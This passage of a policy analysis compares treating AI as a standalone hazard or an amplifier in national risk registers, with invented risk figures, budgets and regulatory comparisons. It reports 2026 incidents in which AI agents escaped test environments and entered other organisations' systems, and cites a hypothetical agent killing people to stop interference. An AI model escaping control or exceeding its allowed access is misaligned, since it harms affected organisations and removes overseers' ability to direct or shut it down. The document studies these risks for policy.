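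No attack was involved, and the product was there to stop attacks, so Chismon's warning about automated defence already has a precedent. Britain plans a national network of AI agents, called Cyber Shield, that will begin by detecting and blocking attacks. Several companies and open-source developers will build the agents, which should provide some variety, but the NCSC will supply the platform and the information about threats. If that information were wrong, agents in many organisations could block legitimate traffic at the same time.

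A shared AI model could go down as suddenly as the computers did in 2024, or it could keep running and give bad advice. People would notice a crash within minutes. But if an update made a popular model slightly worse at spotting dangerous drug combinations or faulty pressure readings, hundreds of hospitals or water companies might follow its advice for weeks before anyone noticed.

Buying from a second supplier gives less protection than it appears to if both products run on the same model or in the same cloud provider's data centres. Companies don't always disclose which model is inside a product, so a customer may not know that two products share one. Different models can also make the same mistake if their developers trained them on similar data.

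AI could be easier to repair in one respect, because a developer that hosts its own model can restore the previous version centrally, without anyone visiting millions of computers. Customers would still have to manage without the AI until that happened. A hospital that had used AI to schedule operations for five years might have nobody left who could do it by hand, in which case even a short outage would be serious.

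Shared dependence also helps attackers. The NCSC judged in 2025 that building AI into critical infrastructure "almost certainly presents an increased attack surface", meaning more places to break in. Someone who found a way to mislead a widely used model could try it on every organisation that used the model. Such an attack would produce a common-cause failure, so a risk estimate that treated the two separately would be too low.

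### From a power cut to a global catastrophe

An infrastructure failure that killed a tenth of humanity would cause about 800 million deaths. People can die quickly without power, since water, sewage, fuel and communications soon fail too. British officials recently raised their impact score for a water supply failure to "catastrophic" after finding that it would disrupt essential services much more than they had expected. But a death toll in the hundreds of millions would probably require months without power or water on several continents. The blackout in Spain and Portugal ended within a day, partly because neighbouring grids still worked.

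Separate grids with different equipment protect the world the way separate suppliers protect the ten services. AI could weaken this protection if operators on several continents gave control to the same model. It could also let one group attack many grids at once, which a shortage of skilled people has made difficult. At $50 a run, a thousand attempts would cost $50,000, although attacks on real networks would probably cost more because those networks have defenders. Even a successful attack on a thousand networks might not last long enough to cause a catastrophe, because engineers can often restore software within days or weeks. The attackers would also have to destroy equipment that takes months to replace.

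A global catastrophe caused by infrastructure failure alone therefore seems possible but unlikely. It is easier to see how a failure could make another disaster much worse. Suppose a million people need hospital treatment in a pandemic, and 10% die with treatment and 30% without it. If hospitals work normally and treat everyone, 100,000 people die. If a failure of shared software closes a fifth of the beds for the whole pandemic, 200,000 people go untreated and the death toll rises to 140,000.

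Now suppose that growing dependence on AI raises the chance of such a failure during the pandemic from 5% to 15%. The expected number of extra deaths then rises from 2,000 to 6,000. AI has made people more vulnerable to the pandemic without making it more likely or the virus more dangerous.

A register that lists each event separately can easily miss the extra deaths when two happen together, as with an earthquake in extreme cold. Its pandemic entry may be based on hospitals having working computers, and its digital failure entry on there being no other emergency. The UK government advises organisations to consider how their plans would work if several emergencies, such as power and water failures, happened at once. For AI, officials would also need to know which services rely on the same model, because entries that look independent in the register may involve services that share a supplier.

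## How the choice changes spending and responsibility

After estimating what AI adds to each hazard, officials still have to decide where to spend money and who should take charge. The classification can affect which programme ministers choose, because the entry they are looking at may show more or less of a programme's benefit, even though the total benefit is the same.

### Three programmes

In the invented figures for the yearly risk of a global catastrophe, the total was 2.0%. Half of that depended on AI: 0.4 percentage points through pandemics, 0.2 through nuclear war, 0.3 through infrastructure failure and 0.1 from AI alone. Suppose a government can afford one of these programmes:

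| Programme | What it achieves | Calculation | Total risk falls by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Removes a fifth of everything AI adds | 0.2 × 1.0 | 0.20 points |
| Pandemic defence | Removes a fifth of pandemic risk | 0.2 × 0.6 | 0.12 points |
| General resilience | Stops a tenth of all catastrophes except those AI causes alone | 0.1 × 1.9 | 0.19 points |

General resilience here means food stocks, backup communications, spare hospital beds and anything else that helps in many kinds of disaster.

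Pandemic defence may reduce risk by less than the table suggests. Two-thirds of the risk it removes depends on AI, and a group or an AI system that can't use a pathogen may try another method. If half of that AI-related risk returns this way, the benefit drops from 0.12 points to 0.08. The half is a guess, and the true share would probably be higher for a general-purpose AI than for a few rogue biologists.

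If the register's AI entry instead covers only the 0.1 points from AI alone, the AI safety programme appears to remove 0.02 points. The other 0.18 points it removes are in other ministries' entries: 0.08 under pandemics, 0.04 under nuclear war and 0.06 under infrastructure failure. Anyone who judged each programme by its own entry would rank AI safety last, although it removes the most risk.

Officials could also make the opposite mistake and move all the risk that depends on AI into the AI entry. Only 0.2 points would then remain under pandemics. This change in accounting alone would make pandemic defence appear to save 0.04 points instead of 0.12, so vaccines would look like a poor investment.

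### What reverses the order

AI safety reduces total risk by only 0.01 percentage points more than general resilience does, so small changes in the assumptions can reverse their order. The table shows the reductions, in percentage points, when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | AI safety | Pandemic defence | General resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Half of the prevented AI-related pandemic risk reappears | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
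| The AI programme removes a tenth, not a fifth | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| AI adds only half as much risk to begin with | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.145 |
| AI safety rules also halve AI's protective effects | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

The last row uses the earlier split, in which harmful uses of AI add 1.2 points of risk and protective uses remove 0.2. Removing a fifth of the harm lowers the risk by 0.24 points, but losing half of the protection raises it by 0.1.

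The fourth row is probably the most important, because nobody knows how much risk AI adds. If the true figure is half the estimate, the AI programme loses half its value, while general resilience loses about a quarter. A government that distrusts its estimates of AI risk therefore has good reason to favour resilience, even if its best guess puts AI safety slightly ahead.

The programmes will also cost different amounts. Suppose AI safety costs £500 million a year, pandemic defence £200 million and general resilience £1 billion. Each £100 million then removes 0.04 points of risk if spent on AI safety, 0.06 if spent on pandemic defence and 0.019 if spent on resilience. Pandemic defence now comes first, or ties with AI safety if half of the AI-related risk reappears. These figures understate the value of resilience because they count only global catastrophes, and spare hospital beds are also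 useful in an ordinary bad winter. The AI programme could cost the public less than £500 million a year, since a law can make developers pay for tests of their own models.

Even the right amount of money achieves little if people don't know which measures to spend it on. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of 76 experts in fields including AI safety, critical infrastructure and weapons of mass destruction. The experts considered 27 measures and judged many of them both effective and technically feasible. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information were among the most popular.

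The survey is encouraging, but it measured opinions, and an expert can call a measure effective without knowing whether it would remove a fifth of the risk or a fiftieth. There is some direct evidence that developers can change how their models behave. OpenAI measured a hundredfold reduction after the Hugging Face attack, for example, but only in one kind of test. Vaccines and disease surveillance have a much longer record. The "fifth" in the AI row is therefore less certain than the one in the pandemic row.

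### Prevention, response and resilience

A government can split its money between programmes. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg) describes three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from ending humanity. This meaning of "resilience" is narrower than the one in the example above, and spare hospital beds would count as response under the paper's definitions.

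A danger has to get through all three layers to cause extinction, so its probability is a product:

extinction risk = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that a catastrophe occurs, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. If c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%, the extinction risk is their product, 0.1%. Halving any of the three halves that risk, even though it means cutting c by five percentage points and e by only two and a half. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to compare relative changes and ask which of the three they can halve most easily.

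They also expect diminishing returns, because the cheapest improvements to a layer usually come first. Reducing each of the three probabilities by a fifth leaves 0.8³, or 51%, of the original risk, which is almost as good as halving one of them and may cost less. So a government with a large budget should usually spend on all three layers, except where the danger is almost certain to get through a layer. For example, a large asteroid that hits the Earth will have global effects whatever people do next, so money for asteroids should go to deflecting them or securing food.

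The two classifications of AI favour different layers:

| Layer | AI as a separate hazard | AI as an amplifier |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Test models, restrict the systems they can reach | Screen DNA orders, repair software, keep people in charge of nuclear launches |
| Response | Detect rogue agents, shut them down | Vaccines, talks between rival governments, backup power |
| Resilience | Shelters and food stocks, if an AI can't find or block them | Shelters and food stocks |

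Treating AI as a separate hazard favours prevention. One of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' examples is an AI agent that kills people to stop them interfering with its goals, and they call the final stage an "agency risk". A deliberate attacker can anticipate how people plan to survive. If such an AI had an 80% or 90% chance of getting through the second and third layers of defence, response and resilience, improving them might be very expensive, and most of the money should go to prevention.

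That reasoning applies to an AI far more capable than any that exists. People contained the agents of 2026 within days, so response still works, and better monitoring would make it faster. A government could reasonably fund both prevention and response, then move money towards prevention if rogue agents became harder to shut down.

Treating AI as an amplifier makes response and resilience look more worthwhile, because a vaccine or a food stock helps whether or not AI contributed to the disaster. There is still a case for prevention, as the right-hand column shows, but most of the preventive measures there protect a laboratory supplier, a network or a missile system rather than changing the AI model.

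In 2020, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues called their AI example an "unseen" risk, meaning that its creators don't know it could do harm. That label is out of date, since the heads of the leading AI companies have themselves warned of extinction. "Accident", the paper's term for harm that people foresee but do not intend, now fits better. The paper's remedies for accidents include fail-safe designs, insurance that makes companies pay for the danger they create and, in some cases, avoiding the technology altogether. All of these put the duty on whoever runs the risky activity.

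One tip for emergency planners is not to keep the plan for a power cut on a computer. Likewise, a hospital's plan for losing its AI system shouldn't depend on the AI.

We can't use the three layers to decide whether the next £100 million should go to AI or to pandemics. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't discuss how to divide money between risks. They also leave open whether it is better to reduce particular risks or the underlying factors, such as poor international cooperation, that weaken every layer. An amplifier like AI could be one of those factors.

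### An owner, a scenario and a budget

Britain makes one department responsible for each risk. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) says this "lead government department" must identify serious risks in its area and make sure there are suitable plans for response and recovery. The arrangement is meant to put the people with the most relevant expertise and powers in charge.

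Pandemics show what this can produce. In the year to June 2026, the government published a pandemic strategy and ran Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic exercise, with national departments, the devolved governments and local emergency planners. On AI, the Cabinet Office describes "large, overlapping risks" to the economy, jobs and social trust, and promises to "continue to explore the challenges".

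Classifying AI as a chronic risk explains only part of this difference. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, and no AI disaster has had a comparable toll. Much of the AI Security Institute's work also has little to do with emergency planning. Still, officials need a scenario to run an exercise, and a chronic risk doesn't come with one. The government also checks 23 national response capabilities against its worst-case scenarios. Unless the classified assessment contains a loss-of-control scenario that the public register omits, that check can't show whether the country could cope with a loss of control.

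An owner isn't enough by itself. Before COVID-19, pandemics had an owner and a high ranking, and the scenario was wrong.

If AI is only an amplifier, responsibility for its risks is spread across the government. The health ministry has to judge whether a model helps people make pathogens, the energy ministry whether it helps them attack the grid, and the defence ministry whether its advice is safe in a crisis. Each needs people who understand the same models, and such people are scarce. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the office, a specialist regulator, had 40 people working on AI safety out of a staff of 140. If those 40 were divided equally among ten ministries, each ministry would have four.

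Spreading the duty can also leave useful work unpaid for. Suppose every ministry thinks that removing 0.01 points of risk is worth £40 million. The AI safety programme costs £500 million and would be worth this much to each of them:

| Ministry | Risk removed from its entries | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.08 points | £320 million |
| Energy and infrastructure | 0.06 points | £240 million |
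| Defence | 0.04 points | £160 million |
| Technology | 0.02 points | £80 million |
| Total | 0.20 points | £800 million |

The programme is worth £300 million more than it costs, but no ministry would pay for it alone. The ministries could agree to share the cost, or the finance ministry could intervene. Giving a single owner a budget for all the risk AI adds is simpler.

A single owner has weaknesses too. In Britain it would probably be the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which wants the AI industry to grow. A minister was asked whether risk modelling for the most advanced AI was adequate. The answer, published in Parallel Parliament in March 2026, did not address this and instead described the AI Security Institute as helping AI to deliver growth while working with companies to manage the risks. Those aims may conflict when test results give a reason to delay a product.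 Other ministries might also stop thinking about AI once it was another department's job.

Either arrangement therefore leaves a gap in expertise. A technology ministry that understands AI models doesn't know how a water company's pumps work, and the people who do may never have tested a model.

### The EU's code and the word "enabling"

Regulators and AI companies have mostly avoided choosing between the two classifications. The clearest example is the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI.) It has definitions for the four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always consider:

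- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN): risks from "enabling" attacks or accidents.
- Cyber offence: risks from "enabling" large, sophisticated cyber attacks.
- Harmful manipulation: risks from "enabling" someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.
- Loss of control: risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

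The first three definitions describe an amplifier. For CBRN and cyber attacks, the code distinguishes the two ways an amplifier works, which are making an attack easier to carry out and increasing its impact. The definition of loss of control doesn't use the word "enabling", because the model is the source of the danger.

The wording also solves a legal problem. Under the AI Act, a "systemic risk" has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Pandemics and cyber attacks are much older than AI, so neither could qualify by itself. The help a model gives an attacker can qualify, so the code in effect treats AI's contribution to another hazard as an AI risk.

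Developers have to look for other risks as well. The code lists features that make a risk more serious, including speed, irreversibility and the ability to trigger other risks or chain reactions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a developer must keep assessing and reducing the risks until every one it has identified is acceptable. A developer therefore can't excuse a high risk of losing control by pointing to a low biological one, whereas a minister ranking risks in a register can decide to spend less on loss of control because pandemics seem worse.

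The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta isn't on the list, so it has to show its compliance another way.

### California, the companies and the scientists

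California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in September 2025, also covers both kinds of risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must have done at least one of these things:

- given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon
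- carried out a cyber attack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

"Materially contribute" is a sensible test for disasters with several causes, because nobody has to decide what share of the deaths AI caused. The "single incident" requirement is more restrictive. A gradual loss of human influence could be far worse than 50 deaths and never meet the definition, so the law covers acute risks much better than chronic ones. Developers report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with earthquakes and wildfires. Its planners therefore get information about AI that planners elsewhere may not, but will need help interpreting it.

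In their safety frameworks, AI companies set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares five of these frameworks with the EU's code. The 2025 versions differed considerably. Meta's covered cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, all older hazards that AI could amplify. OpenAI's tracked similar dangers and added AI that improves itself. The xAI framework had two parts, malicious use and loss of control.

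The frameworks all start from what a model can do. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* does the same and treats the capability as the hazard. In its biological example, the hazard is a model with dangerous knowledge, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass death. A disaster planner would call the pathogen the hazard. Each choice suits whoever makes it, because a company can measure and restrict its model, while a health ministry can do little about the model but can prepare for the disease.

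The International AI Safety Report 2026 sorts risks by how they arise, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. The report is a scientific review and creates no duties, so it could include long-term effects on jobs and human autonomy without having to name anyone to deal with them.

| Rules or report | AI as an amplifier | AI as a separate hazard | Who has to act |
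|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | CBRN, cyber offence, manipulation | Loss of control | Developers, supervised by the AI Office |
| California's law | Help with CBRN weapons | Evading control, serious crimes without human oversight | Developers, which report incidents to the state |
| Company frameworks | Biological, chemical and cyber misuse | Loss of control or self-improvement, in some of them | The company that wrote the framework |
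| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Malicious use | Loss of control | Nobody |

All four avoid the hardest problem of a national risk register, which is comparing AI with hazards such as earthquakes. Three of them deal only with AI developers.

### After the agents escaped

The EU's rules had their first serious test after the incidents of 2026, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the first requests under the new rules covered security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models.

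These questions concern the developers' precautions rather than the victims' defences, so they treat the models as the source of the danger.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission may open formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027. In early December it was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

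The investigations may fail because the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the case raises doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers disagree. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act in the United States has a similar gap. A research exemption makes sense if the danger comes from customers misusing a finished product, but it makes less sense if the model itself is the hazard, because the danger then begins in the laboratory.

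Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed stricter rules for the United States in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, let outsiders test them and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

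Testing would help against both misuse and loss of control. The waiting period fits the separate-hazard view better, since a health or energy ministry would have no obvious reason to regulate how one AI helps to build another. Amodei runs Anthropic, which these rules would cover and which may find them easier to follow than smaller rivals would. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. This conflict of interest doesn't show that the measures would fail, and some of them would also slow Anthropic down.

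### A double entry

A national register could combine the two classifications as the EU's code does. It would have a scored entry for loss of control, with its own scenario and owner, and a required line about AI under every other hazard. With the invented figures, it would look like this:

| Entry | Yearly risk | Part that depends on AI | Lead ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 0.6% | 0.4 points | Health |
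| Nuclear war | 0.7% | 0.2 points | Defence |
| Infrastructure failure | 0.6% | 0.3 points | Energy and infrastructure |
| Loss of control | 0.1% | 0.1 points | Technology |
| Total | 2.0% | 1.0 point | |

Each line would explain how AI changes the hazard, give a range instead of a single figure, and name the models and the date that the evidence comes from. Readers could then see that a line based on a trial of 2025 models was out of date. Each line would also assign actions. The line on pandemics, for example, might assign the technology ministry to arrange tests of new models and the health ministry to improve outbreak detection.

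Britain already has parts of this. Its risk owners must provide evidence of how AI affects their risks, and its technology department keeps loss-of-control scenarios in a separate register. Britain lacks a public score for loss of control and a public line showing how much AI matters to each of the other entries. The EU has something similar for one hazard, cyber incidents. In July 2026 the European Commission published a plan for AI in cybersecurity, which treats AI as able to make these incidents larger and faster. One of the plan's actions is to build a European capacity for evaluating models, which would also support the AI Office. The same testers can then serve both AI regulators and network defenders.

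Readers should add up only the "yearly risk" column, since adding both would give 3.0%, half as much again as the true total.

Attacks that no person directs, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on its own, would count under loss of control. If 0.05 percentage points of the pandemic risk were of this kind, the pandemic entry would fall to 0.55%, loss of control would rise to 0.15%, and the total would stay at 2.0%. The rule won't settle every case. For example, a criminal might tell an agent to steal from one company, and the agent might unexpectedly shut down a hospital.

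Claims about benefits are harder to keep separate. If the AI safety programme removes a fifth of the risk that AI adds, and pandemic defence then removes a fifth of the remaining pandemic risk, together they reduce the risk by 0.304 points. Adding their separate estimates would give 0.32. The overcount is small because the programmes are small. If each removed half, the separate estimates would add up to 0.8 points, but the actual reduction would be 0.7. A finance ministry should therefore ask for a joint estimate when two large programmes affect the same risk.

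Describing AI's effect on every risk in a national register looks affordable. Britain's register has 87 standalone risks. If an AI specialist spent ten days a year on each, the work would take 870 days a year, or about four full-time staff. Many of the descriptions could be very short, since there is little to write about AI's effect on a volcanic eruption. But four good specialists are hard to find, and a ministry that couldn't get help might copy the same vague paragraph into every entry.

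If AI gets a line in every entry, people will ask for the same treatment for climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the rest of Britain's 26 chronic risks. Giving each of them a line in all 87 entries would add 2,262 lines, more than people would read. AI has a stronger claim than most because its effects are changing quickly. Climate change also has a good claim, at least in the entries for floods, droughts and heat waves.

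Shared duties can also leave gaps. The health and technology ministries may each assume that the other is watching biology models. Naming one owner for each action, as well as for each risk, would reduce this danger.

The Cabinet Office is reviewing how it assesses risks, including whether to use several scenarios for one risk, and plans to start applying the lessons in 2027. It could first try the double entry on a few risks, such as pandemics, cyber attacks on electricity and digital resilience failure. Two teams could independently write the AI line for each. If their estimates differed by a factor of ten, the figures wouldn't be ready to publish, but the descriptions and the list of who does what might still be useful.
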